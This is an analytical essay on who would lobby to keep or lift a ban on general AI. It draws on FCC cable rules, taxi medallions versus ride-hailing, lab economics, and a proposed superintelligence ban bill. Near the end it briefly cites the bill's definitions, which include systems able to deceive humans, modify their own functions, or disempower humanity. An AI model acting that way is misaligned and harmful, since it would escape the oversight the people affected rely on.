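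The FCC probably restricted cable partly because it believed in local television and partly because broadcasters gave it reasons to apply that belief far more widely than the evidence supported. In both the Riverton and San Diego cases, the commissioners chose to protect broadcasters after their own examiner had recommended against it. This pattern is suspicious, but cable companies had lobbied the commissioners too, and the pattern would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof for regulatory capture.

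### When a regulator needs the incumbent

The FCC had a legal duty to distribute television service fairly among communities, and it relied on private stations to provide that service, so it needed them to stay in business. In 1959 a Senate committee said that the public had no particular interest in whether any given broadcaster succeeded, only in whether a failure left a community with worse service. This distinction is sensible but was hard to apply in a place like Riverton, which depended on one station.

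Legislators could put an AI regulator in the same position. Suppose they ban general AI and tell an agency to make sure every rural clinic has a certified tool for reading medical scans. One company supplies the clinics at a loss, which it covers with profits from city hospitals. If the agency allowed general AI, the hospitals would switch to it and the company might drop the clinics. The company could therefore argue that lifting the ban would harm rural patients. It might be right, but its argument would be just as strong after researchers had learned how to control general AI.

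The agency could protect the clinics at a lower cost than the ban does. It might pay for their tools, or require the makers of general AI to serve them. The FCC proposed a similar condition when it offered to let Carter Mountain build its relay if the cable systems carried the local station. A company that wanted to keep the ban would have reason to argue that such measures were inadequate.

The wording of the legal test would also matter. Cable companies in large markets had to prove that their service was consistent with the "healthy maintenance" of broadcasting, so a station's finances could count against them. A tool firm's lost sales would be irrelevant if the developer of a general AI had to show only that people could control it. But if the developer had to show that its system served "the public interest", tool firms could present their losses at the hearing as losses to patients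 or schools.

The FCC did change its mind, partly because economists could study cities where it had exempted existing cable systems from its limits. A complete ban on general AI would leave an agency with no such exceptions to learn from.

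## How did taxi medallion holders use safety against ride-hailing?

Taxi owners in many American cities held permits called medallions, and in 2014 a medallion in New York could cost more than $1 million. By then, companies such as Uber and Lyft let people order a ride in a private car through a phone app, a service known as ride-hailing. The taxi industry campaigned against them mainly on safety grounds. Some of its complaints were justified, but it failed to keep the new companies out of most cities.

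### How a permit came to cost a million dollars

In the 1930s New York had at least 16,900 taxis, and the city's aldermen thought that so many cabs held down drivers' earnings and clogged the streets. In 1937 they passed the Haas Act, which capped the number of medallions at 13,595. Existing holders could keep their medallions for an annual fee or sell them to anyone the city approved. New York's Taxi Medallion Task Force (2020), which studied the later collapse, thought the cap and the right to sell together made medallions a valuable asset.

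Some owners let their licences expire, and by the 1940s only 11,787 were active. The number stayed there for half a century. Mayor Ed Koch tried to issue more in 1985 and failed, and the city held its first auction in 1996.

| Date | Price of one medallion | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|
| After the Second World War | $2,500 | Average |
| 1961 | $21,000 to $23,000 | Reported value |
| 1985 | $100,000 | Reported value |
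| September 1997 | $233,210 | Highest auction bid by an individual |
| May 2008 | $524,000 | Auction price for an individual |
| March 2014 | $1,164,378 | Average at auction for medallions sold in pairs |
| January 2018 | $188,796 | Average resale |
| November 2019 | $164,518 | Average resale |

New York City both regulated and sold medallions, so it had its own reason to want high prices. It made $855 million from sales between 2002 and 2014, according to iNFOnews' *Panel says ‘mission-driven’ investors should help cabbies*. In 2014, when Uber had already been in the city for two years, a pamphlet for one of the medallion auctions showed a graph of rising prices under the heading "It's Better than the Stock Market".

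### Who had the most to lose

Mohammed Hoque, a driver from Queens who earned about $30,000 a year, bought a medallion in 2014 with a loan that reportedly required him to pay $1.7 million. His purchase is an extreme example of Tullock's transitional gains trap, since he stood to lose far more from new competition than someone who had bought a medallion in 1961.

The trap also caught many people who had bought early and cheaply, because they had borrowed against their medallions as prices rose. In a survey by the city's taxi commission, 85 percent of 457 owner-drivers had done this, often to buy a house or a car or to pay for college. The median debt among owner-drivers in the survey was about $499,000, roughly three times what a medallion sold for in late 2019.

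Lenders also had money at stake. Three credit unions that specialised in medallion loans had about $1 billion of these loans when they failed, and the federal fund that insures credit unions lost an estimated $765.5 million. In Chicago, businesses that lent to or insured taxi companies joined a lawsuit against the city for letting Uber compete, according to appeals judge Richard Posner's 2016 opinion in *Illinois Transportation Trade v. City of Chicago*.

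Speculation probably accounted for part of the price of a New York medallion, on top of the value of the cap. Federal inspectors found that the failed credit unions had often based loans on inflated medallion prices rather than on what a taxi could earn. The New York Times reporter Brian M. Rosenthal found that some industry leaders had deliberately overpaid for medallions to push prices up. Average daily fares per taxi fell by 52 percent between September 2013 and September 2019, while medallion prices fell by about 86 percent. The larger fall in medallion prices doesn't prove that there was a bubble, because owners' costs did not halve along with fares, so profits must have fallen by more than fares did. But owners had the same reason to defend the price they had paid, whether the cap or speculation had raised it.

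### "Who's Driving You?"

In 2013 the taxi industry's American trade group, the Taxicab, Limousine & Paratransit Association, and its communications firm, Melwood Global, launched a campaign called "Who's Driving You?", according to Chauffeur Driven's *Q&A with John Boit and Dave Sutton of Melwood Global*. The Daily Dot reported that the industry chose to campaign on safety because it knew it could not match Uber and Lyft on price, number of cars or driver recruitment.

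The campaign's main complaint was about background checks. Many cities checked taxi drivers' fingerprints against criminal records, whereas Uber and Lyft paid private companies to search records by name and other personal details. A fingerprint check can expose an applicant who gives a false name, but the records it uses may list an arrest without showing that prosecutors later dropped the charge.

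There was good evidence that the companies' checks missed people who should have failed. Massachusetts ran its own checks on more than 122,000 ride-hailing drivers and turned down 12,735 of them, a result that the taxi campaign publicised, according to TriplePundit. In 2017 Colorado officials examined a random sample of drivers and found that some had passed despite disqualifying criminal histories, according to *Rideshare and Taxi Safety* (2026) by GAO, which audits the US government for Congress. But Massachusetts did not use fingerprints either, so its result supports having the state run the checks rather than the fingerprinting that the taxi industry was demanding.

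The complaint about insurance was also well founded at first. Ordinary car insurance often excludes carrying paying passengers, and Uber's own cover originally had a gap while a driver was waiting for a request. On New Year's Eve 2013, a driver in San Francisco struck and killed a six-year-old girl while he was logged in to Uber without a passenger. Uber said he was not working for it at the time. The next year, California passed a law requiring cover whenever a driver had the app on. Legislators could fix this problem without limiting the number of cars.

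Less evidence supported the argument about vehicle inspections. Cities inspected taxis closely, while ride-hailing drivers used their own cars. Posner replied that part-time drivers were believed to cover fewer miles than taxi drivers, so their cars would wear out more slowly, but he cited no data for this.

In June 2016 the taxi association and the National Limousine Association jointly called for fingerprint checks on everyone who drives passengers for a fee. According to METRO Magazine's *Major associations call for fingerprinting of drivers* (2016), most of their members' drivers in large and medium-sized cities already had to pass such a check, so nearly all the new cost would have fallen on Uber and Lyft. The proposal is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than it would be if it had mainly put new limits on the associations' own members. Some in the taxi industry also argued that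 if officials settled on looser standards for ride-hailing, taxis should be allowed to follow them too. That would make competition fairer but do nothing for a passenger worried about her driver.

PAVE, a nonprofit that works with survivors of sexual assault, joined the limousine association's "Ride Responsibly" campaign and asked supporters to write to officials in all 50 states. PAVE's concern about passengers was much harder to question than the association's, and their partnership was close to the cooperative kind of coalition that Yandle and Smith described. PAVE told its supporters that all taxi and limousine drivers had to give fingerprints, but GAO found that neither Rhode Island nor Miami-Dade County in Florida required this of taxi drivers.

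### The vote in Austin

The largest public test of the fingerprint argument came in Austin, Texas, where the city council had adopted ride-hailing rules that included fingerprint checks. Uber and Lyft collected more than 25,000 signatures for an alternative, Proposition 1. It would have kept most of the council's rules, as JD Supra explains, but let the companies keep using their own checks. Both companies threatened to leave Austin if it failed.

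Uber and Lyft spent $8.7 million on the campaign, while their opponents raised $132,000 from about 500 contributions, according to Quartz's *Uber and Lyft have finally lost a game of political hardball*. On 7 May 2016, Austin voters rejected Proposition 1 by 48,673 votes to 38,539, according to The Texas Tribune's *Austin's Proposition 1 Defeated* (2016). The companies had spent about $226 for every vote they won, and both stopped operating in the city within days.

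Austin doesn't fit a simple story about capture well. The newcomers outspent everyone, and voters still chose the stricter rule. In the margarine referendums, voters had usually rejected restrictions on the cheaper product. Austin's voters may have cared about safety, or resented the flood of mail and text messages. Uber had accepted fingerprinting in Houston for over a year, so Uber and Lyft may have been wrong to claim that it made their business impossible. A driver quoted by the Institute for Justice (2016) said instead that the city had chosen rules it knew would drive the companies out.

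### Were taxis safer?

Nobody has good enough data to say whether passengers are more likely to be assaulted in a ride-hailing car than in a taxi. In Chicago police records for 2023 to 2025, GAO counted 95 assaults connected with ride-hailing and 14 connected with taxis, including attacks on drivers. If ride-hailing provided more than about seven times as many trips as taxis, its rate per trip was lower.

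All ten of the sexual assaults in the Chicago figures involved ride-hailing, but ten is a small number. If ride-hailing had seven times as many trips as taxis and the same risk per trip, there would still be about a one in four chance that all ten would involve it.

The Los Angeles figures are even easier to misuse because the police database had no code for taxi drivers as suspects. Between 2021 and 2023, police recorded 135 assaults in which a ride-hailing driver was a suspect and, because of the missing code, none in which a taxi driver was.

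Uber and Lyft reported 4,469 sexual assaults of the most serious kinds and 52 fatal assaults in 2021 and 2022. For Uber, the sexual assaults came to about one per million trips. The true rate is probably higher, because many victims never report an assault. Both companies refused to give GAO unpublished figures for later years, and none of the four taxi companies GAO interviewed publishes such figures. Even perfect counts for each service would not show whether fingerprinting helps. A better test would compare similar cities with and without a fingerprinting rule, before and after it began.

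Researchers know more about road deaths, though they have disagreed sharply. Ride-hailing might prevent deaths by giving drunk people another way home, or cause them by putting more cars on the road. Most early studies compared cities before and after Uber arrived. The economists John Barrios, Yael Hochberg and Hanyi Yi used this approach and estimated that ride-hailing raised traffic deaths by about 3 percent, while other researchers found a fall or no clear change.

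Anderson and Davis (2021), in *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities*, argued that the date Uber arrives in an area is a poor measure of how much people there use it. A city centre might have thousands of trips a month and a suburb hardly any, yet both count as having Uber from the same day. Arrival explained less than 3 percent of the variation in use between neighbourhoods. Anderson and Davis obtained monthly trip data from Uber for each census tract, an area of a few thousand people, and compared it with federal records of fatal crashes.

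When they used arrival dates, their own results were inconsistent and not statistically significant. With the trip data, they estimated that ride-hailing had reduced alcohol-related traffic deaths by 6.1 percent and all traffic deaths by 4.0 percent. The effect was concentrated at night and on weekends, as would be expected if fewer people were driving drunk. In a later version, discussed in Marginal Revolution's *Uber and Traffic Fatalities* (2023), they estimated that all traffic deaths fell by 5.4 percent in the areas where ride-hailing operates.

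The 2021 version valued the lives saved at $2.3 billion to $5.4 billion a year. At roughly $10 million a life, a common figure in American regulation, that is 230 to 540 people. This is many more than the 26 fatal assaults a year that Uber and Lyft reported, although it doesn't offset the sexual assaults. Anderson and Davis could not randomly assign Uber to neighbourhoods, so something else that changed in the places where Uber grew might explain part of the result. If they are right, banning ride-hailing would have caused more deaths. Their finding is an argument against fingerprinting only if the requirement greatly reduces the number of drivers.

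### Why the medallion holders mostly lost

New York's taxi medallions protected their owners only from competition for street hails. Other licensed cars could take booked trips, but taxis could not, and under city rules they had removed their dispatch radios by 1987. A phone app made booking a car almost as quick as hailing one, and Uber could enter as a "black car" service, an existing category for booked trips that customers mostly did not pay for in cash. Taxis still had the exclusive right to street hails in the busiest part of Manhattan, but this right was now worth much less.

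In other cities Uber started operating first and dealt with the law later. Chicago did not regulate it until 2014. Once people were using the service every week, a council that restricted it would be taking something away from them. In 2015, for example, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, and the city council tried to cap the number of for-hire cars. Uber added a "de Blasio" setting to its app that showed customers the long waits it predicted under the cap, and urged them to complain. The city dropped the plan. The number of for-hire vehicles, then about 60,000, nearly doubled over the next three years.

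State legislatures also overruled cities that wanted tougher rules. A year after the Austin vote, Texas took over regulating ride-hailing and did not require fingerprints, and Uber and Lyft returned. Florida bars Broward and Miami-Dade counties from setting their own background checks for ride-hailing drivers, although Broward still requires fingerprints from taxi drivers. Taxi owners had built their influence with city governments and had less of it with state legislatures.

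The taxi companies also lost in the federal courts. In the Chicago case they argued that the city had taken their property by letting Uber compete. Posner answered that owning a medallion gave them the right to run a taxi but not to be "free from competition", just as a licence for a coffee shop does not let its owner stop a tea shop from opening. He wrote that people might still be using horse-drawn cabs if new technology needed the consent of the businesses it threatened. He accepted that the companies would have had a claim if the city had confiscated their medallions.

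They also argued that the city had treated them unequally by regulating Uber more lightly. Posner thought the services differed enough to justify this, just as cities may require licenses for dogs but not for cats. A person who hails a taxi usually knows nothing about the driver, so the city has good reason to screen drivers and fix fares. An Uber customer, by contrast, agrees to terms in advance and sees the driver's name and picture.

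In this case judges left Chicago free to allow Uber, as they had left Pennsylvania free to ban margarine in the Powell case. Once legislators change their minds about banning a rival, protected firms can seldom count on a court to keep it illegal.

### Whom did New York's 2018 cap protect?

New York limited ride-hailing in 2018 by pausing most new for-hire vehicle licences for a year, and it extended the pause in 2019. Medallion owners had pushed for a cap, according to Northeastern University's *Yellow taxis are declining, but it’s complicated*. The law required officials to study matters such as congestion and drivers' incomes. Fingerprints were not at issue because New York already required them.

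The cap came too late to restore medallion prices. By March 2018 the city had about 130,000 licensed for-hire vehicles, nearly ten for every medallion. Early that year taxis made 296,000 trips a day, down from 485,000 in 2014, while the app companies made 600,000. Medallion prices stayed around $200,000 through 2019, though they might have fallen further without the cap.

People who already had a for-hire licence probably gained more, because before the pause the city had been licensing about 2,000 new vehicles a month, and each one competed with them for passengers. Uber and Lyft, which had broken the taxi owners' hold on the market, lost room to grow but gained some protection from new competitors. A new app company could no longer build a fleet from newly licensed cars and would have to attract drivers who already worked for someone else.

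### Paying off the owners

New South Wales, the Australian state that includes Sydney, legalised ride-hailing in December 2015 and promised the taxi industry A$250 million in assistance. Passengers, who had gained from the new competition, funded this through a levy of A$1 on each taxi and ride-hailing trip from February 2018. Licence owners were first paid only A$20,000 a licence, for at most two licences, although Sydney licences had once sold for around A$400,000. They kept campaigning, and the state later offered a further A$150,000 for each Sydney licence and extended the levy.

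In January 2020, the New York task force proposed that the city help buy medallion loans and forgive part of them (City & State, 2020). Drivers went on a hunger strike in October 2021 to demand more help. The city then made a deal with Marblegate, the largest holder of medallion loans, to reduce eligible loans to $200,000. The city would pay $30,000 of each loan and guarantee the remaining $170,000.

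*Distressed Drivers*, a 2022 law review note, argues that the unusual circumstances of the crash justified public help. The case is strongest for people who bought from the city after it had advertised medallions as a better investment than shares, and weaker for investors who understood the risk. Buyers who expect a rescue may also pay even more for the next government-granted privilege. Both governments paid after ride-hailing had arrived, which was too late to soften the owners' opposition. A legislature that wanted to make an AI ban easier to lift might therefore have to settle compensation in advance.

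### Starting without permission

Uber could start before lawmakers decided whether to allow it because drivers already owned cars and customers already owned phones. A company that wanted to train general AI would probably need a large data centre with thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Officials could notice the data centre and close it before the company had any customers. There would then be no users to complain to the mayor and no popular service for a state legislature to protect, so tool-AI firms could expect a ban to hold better than the medallion system did.

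A rival might still get around the ban. A company with a lawful data centre for tool AI could train a more capable system there, much as Uber used the black-car licence to compete with taxis. Running a finished model also takes far less equipment than training it, so a general AI built in another country, or leaked online, could reach users without a new data centre. Regulators who watched only the largest sites might then have to restrict something many voters already used, as New York's council tried to do in 2015.

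## Would frontier labs or narrow-tool firms profit from a ban on general AI?

A firm would profit from a ban on general AI if it would otherwise lose more business to general AI than it could gain by using or selling it. Narrow-tool firms are the most obvious winners, but those that rent their models from a frontier lab would also miss out on better models. The labs would lose the product they set out to build, but they might earn more in the first years of a ban than they do now, because they could stop paying for ever larger training runs.

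### Losing customers and gaining a better model

Suppose a company that sells contract-checking software has sales of 100 while general AI is banned. If legislators lifted the ban, the company would lose 40 percent of those sales to general AI. It could also build better models into its own product, which would raise the remaining sales by 20 percent. Its sales would then be 60 × 1.2 = 72, so the ban is worth 28 in sales to the company.

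If general AI took only 10 percent of sales, the company would have 90 × 1.2 = 108 without the ban, and the ban would cost it 8. With *s* for the share of sales lost and *g* for the growth in the rest, the company breaks even when (1 − *s*)(1 + *g*) = 1, which gives:

*s* = *g* ÷ (1 + *g*)

| Growth in the remaining sales | Loss of sales at which the company breaks even |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 16.7% |
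| 50% | 33.3% |
| 100% | 50% |

Two companies that expected to lose the same share of customers could therefore disagree about the ban. Since nobody would be selling general AI while the ban lasted, a manager would see the 100 in her accounts but could only guess at the 72 or the 108. That uncertainty might make her cautious about repeal.

The calculation also assumes that the company keeps the benefit of better models, but the lab that supplies them might take some of it. Suppose the lab charges 30 percent of the company's sales under the ban and 40 percent for the better models that would follow repeal. Under the ban, the company keeps 70 of its 100 in sales. If it would lose only 10 percent of its customers after repeal, its sales would rise to 108, but it would keep 60 percent of that, or about 65. The ban would then be worth about 5 to the company.

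A ban would also stop only some of the competition from labs. In early February 2026, shares in legal publishers and software companies, including Thomson Reuters and RELX, fell sharply after Anthropic released add-ons that let its Claude assistant do legal and other office work. The timing suggests that investors expected labs to take customers from these companies. But an assistant that works under a lawyer's direction is tool AI, so Anthropic could keep selling it under a ban. The ban would protect only the additional business that the publishers would have lost to general AI.

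### When a firm doesn't rent its model

A firm that trains its own narrow model would usually have less to lose from a ban. For example, a company whose program reads medical scans gains little when a lab improves its general assistant. If better models from other companies would raise its sales by only 5 percent, it would profit from the ban once general AI threatens about 5 percent of its business. Its patient data and medical approvals may also protect its profits from new competitors.

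Whether older professional services companies would profit from a ban depends largely on who gets the savings from general AI. Suppose a law firm has fees of 100 and staff costs of 70, which leaves a profit of 30. Without a ban, its clients use general AI to do half of the work themselves, and the firm uses it to cut the staff cost of the remaining work from 35 to 14. If the firm can still charge 50 for that work, its profit rises to 36. But competition from other law firms with the same technology might push the fees down to 30, leaving a profit of 16.

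Repealing the ban would benefit the partners if fees held up and hurt them if fees collapsed. Many of their employees would lose their jobs either way, so those employees would have a steadier interest in keeping the ban than the partners would.

### Cursor and its suppliers

The programming tool Cursor depended on labs that were also its competitors. It became popular partly because it let programmers choose between models from different companies, according to The Indian Express's *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were selling their own coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, while Cursor still sold access to their models.

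Cursor grew quickly despite this. *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* (2026), by Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts Cursor's revenue at $65 million in November 2024 and $200 million in April 2025. Its valuation rose from $2.5 billion in January 2025 to $29.3 billion that November, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Investors did not price Cursor as if the labs were about to take most of its customers.

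In June 2026 SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's xAI in February, agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, and that it was already training a model jointly with Cursor. SpaceX completed the purchase in August.

On 28 August OpenAI said it would end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November and would not supply new ones. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (OpenAI, 2026) explained that the contract let OpenAI cancel after a change of owner, and that OpenAI could not trust SpaceX to follow OpenAI's terms. Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken those terms. OpenAI added that it had "a new level of accountability" for the use of its upcoming model, Astra.

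These were plausible reasons, but the decision would also have hurt a competitor. IDC, a market-research firm, judged in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the decision strengthened Codex and turned access to models into "a competitive instrument".

Losing OpenAI's models was much less of a threat to Cursor than it would have been to a company that had built its whole product on one lab's model. OpenAI's models handled only about 5 percent of Cursor's traffic, according to Cursor co-founder Michael Truell. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reported that Anthropic promised to keep adding computing power for Claude in Cursor. Customers could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts, but they would have had to pay OpenAI separately, and the connection would not have worked for autocomplete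 or background agents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026).

OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access to its models. On 12 November it extended that access without setting a new cutoff date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, and two days later OpenAI announced a new agreement to keep its models there, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. The deal covers the GPT-6 family, including Astra, and adds stronger protections on how people use the models and their output, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

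Neither company disclosed the price, and OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. According to Clubic, the news site TechCrunch guessed that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public. The new protections could equally mean that OpenAI got what it had asked for in August.

The purchase also changed what Cursor would want from a ban. When Cursor was independent, a ban would have protected it from AI that could replace programmers, but would also have stopped the models it offered from improving. It now belongs to a company that trains frontier models and could hope to sell general AI. Other narrow-tool firms that become this valuable may also be bought before they lobby to keep a ban.

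### The generalist and the specialist

Labs and the firms that adapt their models can also share an interest in regulation that doesn't keep anyone out of the market. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study this as a game between a "generalist", which builds a general-purpose model, and a "domain specialist", which adapts it for a field such as law or medicine.

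A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist, or both. The generalist then invests in the model's safety and performance, the specialist improves it further, and they share the revenue. Costs rise with the square of each player's investment, so each improvement costs more than the last. Safer products earn more revenue. If either player drops out, both get nothing.

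Another version of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) simplifies the game so that the players invest only in safety. The table works through its example, assuming the players split the revenue equally, with profits multiplied by 400 to avoid small decimals.

| Rule | Safety after the generalist's turn | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
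| No minimum | 0.25 | 0.50 | 75 | 75 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 98 | 2 |
| Generalist must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |

A minimum safety level for the specialist can cause what Laufer and colleagues call backfiring. Without any rule, the two players reach a safety level of 0.50. With a minimum of 0.49, the generalist knows that the specialist must reach that level to sell anything, so it stops investing in safety and leaves all of that work to the specialist. The product becomes slightly less safe, and the specialist loses nearly all its profit.

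When the rule sets high minimums for both players, each invests more than it would have chosen to, and both earn more because each benefits from the other's investment. Without the law, the generalist would not believe a promise from the specialist to invest this much, because the specialist moves last and would do better by breaking it. The players would therefore together pay up to 50 to have the law.

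Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one weak rule aimed at the specialist will backfire whenever costs take this squared form and both players would invest in safety and performance even without a rule. Under a somewhat narrower condition, some rules benefit both players. In simulations, rules still backfired when the players could choose how to split the revenue after learning the rules. But the proofs cover only one generalist and one specialist, and they leave competition between several firms to later research.

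The model contains no ban and no rival product, so it cannot predict who would defend a ban on general AI. It does offer an explanation, other than altruism or a wish to exclude competitors, for why firms ask for regulation. It also suggests that a narrow-tool firm should care about which company has to pay for safety. For example, a contract-checking company might support a lab's campaign to keep the ban while fighting the same lab over who must do the audits.

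### What the labs would lose

Investors in frontier labs have paid for the chance of much better products, some of which a ban would outlaw. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the largest initial public offering in history according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). We can't tell from the share price how much of the company's value depends on general AI, since investors also expect better tools.

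The labs' spending is a clearer sign of how much they are betting on future models. *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, but only 27 percent of it, about $2.4 billion, went to serving paying customers. The rest paid for training, research and free users, among other things. The article also cites a report that OpenAI could use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 while taking in $35 billion in revenue.

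Companies that borrowed for AI would also still owe the money after a ban. Világgazdaság puts AI-related borrowing in 2026 at more than $500 billion, including $279 billion by the giant technology companies that run cloud services and data centres. The borrowers could use their data centres to run AI tools the ban allows instead of training general AI, but they would need enough customers to use the capacity.

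Lenders were already treating some of these companies as riskier. Over three months in late 2026, the extra return they demanded for the risk of default rose by 5.57 percentage points for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, and by 1.78 points for the software and cloud company Oracle.

### What a frozen frontier would be worth

If a ban left existing models legal but prohibited training better ones, a lab could stop spending money on developing its next model. A hypothetical lab with revenue of $30 billion a year that spends $8 billion on serving customers and $25 billion on training, research and free users loses $3 billion a year. If it could cut the $25 billion to $5 billion under the ban and keep its revenue, it would make a profit of $17 billion a year. At a 10 percent discount rate, that profit would be worth $170 billion if it continued forever.

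Suppose that without a ban the lab has a 20 percent chance of leading the market for general AI, which would make it worth $4 trillion. Otherwise it falls behind and is worth $50 billion. Its expected value without a ban is then 0.2 × 4,000 + 0.8 × 50, or $840 billion. Although the ban would turn the lab's yearly loss into a large profit, it would cut the company's value by about four-fifths.

A lab that was far behind would gain from the ban. With a 2 percent chance of building general AI first, it would be worth only $129 billion without the ban, so the ban would make its owners $41 billion better off. The owners would break even at a chance of about 3 percent. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the labs least likely to build general AI first would gain the most from a law that stopped everyone. The calculation counts only money. An owner who thought general AI might kill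 billions of people would have another reason to accept the ban, even at a loss.

Anthropic has tried a small, temporary slowdown. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had postponed the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January, to strengthen its safeguards. Világgazdaság wrote that shareholders might welcome the slower pace because Anthropic could concentrate on earning money from its existing models.

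That is one newspaper's opinion, and a six-week delay is a weak test of it. UA.News notes that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued, and investors could still expect the new model. Anthropic also risked losing customers to labs that had not paused, whereas a legal freeze would hold back every lab it covered.

### How a lab could come to defend the ban

A lab's interests could change after a ban had been in force for several years. The first shareholders would have taken the loss, and later buyers would have paid about $170 billion for a company that earned $17 billion a year. The lab might have dismissed many of its researchers and switched its training centres to serving paying customers. By the time legislators considered repeal, the lab's chance of winning the market for general AI might have fallen from 20 percent to 2 percent, so its new owners would be better off keeping the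 ban.

This resembles Tullock's transitional gains trap, except that the first owners would have lost money when the rule began. By this time the labs could be the largest incumbents in the tool market. They would own the best models the ban allows, sell directly to the public, supply many of the narrow-tool firms, and still employ the lobbyists who had once opposed the ban.

A lab could also prepare for the ban to end. It might keep its best researchers, pay them to study how to control general AI, and wait for legislators to let it start training. If it still thought it would probably win, it would lobby for repeal. A conditional ban would encourage this more than a permanent one, because the lab would have a reason to work on meeting the conditions.

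### Competition from free models

A ban that stopped frontier AI from advancing would be worth much less to the labs if other companies could catch up. Open-weight models make this more likely because their developers publish the trained parameters, which anyone with suitable computers can download and run. Amazon, for example, introduced an open-weight model called Ergo in late 2026, according to Világgazdaság.

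Suppose the law forbids only models better than the best existing ones, and open-weight developers reach that level after three years. Customers will then pay a lab little more than the cost of running a model. If the lab's profit falls from $17 billion a year to $2 billion, the value of the frozen frontier drops from $170 billion to about $57 billion.

A firm that rents its model would benefit from this competition. The contract-checking company could switch to a free model if the lab supplying its current one raised the price or threatened to cut it off. It would have less reason to want the ban lifted, since its suppliers would treat it better. But new contract-checking companies could use the same free model, and they would compete away some of its excess profit unless it had something else they could not copy.

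The labs would do better under a law that prohibited all large training runs but exempted the models they already had. Competitors behind them could then not catch up by training large models, though they might still learn to do more with small ones. The labs might also ask for limits on open-weight models, arguing that nobody can recall a dangerous model after people have downloaded it. This is a real problem, but the limits would also help labs that were losing customers to free models.

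Aguirre's plan would protect the labs less than this. Its cap on training compute is at least ten times what the big models of early 2025 used, so others could catch up with those models and the leaders could keep improving theirs for a while.

### Who would want to keep it longest?

Narrow-tool firms with their own models and hard-to-copy data would probably have the most lasting interest in prolonging a ban. The maker of the scan-reading program would lose little from a freeze in general models and could not easily start selling general AI itself. It would want the ban as much in the tenth year as in the first, unless a lab bought it or new competitors eroded its extra profit. But many such firms would be small and might free-ride on others' lobbying.

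Firms that rent their models would be less reliable supporters of a ban. They would want it when they thought general AI was about to take their customers, but might oppose it when better models seemed more valuable. A good open-weight model would make them more reliable supporters, but only if they also had loyal customers or data that kept newcomers out. Older companies would split similarly, depending on whether they expected general AI to replace what they sold or only lower their costs.

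Frontier labs would matter most because of their size, and they are the hardest to predict. If investors' hopes for general AI are even roughly right, a ban would hurt nearly all of them at first. Later, a lab that had given up on general AI could become the ban's richest defender, while a lab that had kept its research team together would be funding the campaign to repeal it.

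## How could the legal line between tools and general AI be drawn against a competitor?

Under a ban on general AI, an official would have to decide which products are general AI and which are tools. The law could base that decision on how much computing went into training a system, what the system can do, how long it works alone, how many tasks it covers, or what its maker says it is for. Each test would ban a different set of products, so a company could lobby for whichever one spared its own product and banned a competitor's.

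Three invented companies show how much the choice matters. An imaging company trained its own model with 2 × 10²² operations. The model finds tumours on scans better than most radiologists do, but a doctor signs every report. A coding company sells an agent that can work on software all night without human input. It rents a frontier lab's model, which took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and fine-tunes it (trains it a little further) on the company's own data. An assistant company sells a program that answers questions and drafts documents for people in many occupations, one request at a time. Its engineers trained the model efficiently, using only 8 × 10²⁴ operations. On a test of 100 kinds of office work, the assistant beats a typical professional at 40, equals one at 30 and does worse at 30.

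### The bill in Congress

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, draws more than one line, and its permanent ban depends on what a system can do. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the text defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Casar also drew attention to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

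The bill's temporary pause depends mainly on how much computation was used to train a system. It covers "advanced" systems, which the House version generally defines as those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The head of the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that threshold every year. The Standard reports that during the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. So companies could apparently keep selling models already on the market, but could not improve them. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI. The pause would not cover a system below the threshold, like the imaging company's.

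Stan writes that after the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The department could also order a company to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be barred from the AI industry for ten. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". With penalties like these, a cautious company would avoid selling any product that might be illegal. A vague definition could therefore keep some legal products off the market, which would benefit competitors whose products were clearly legal.

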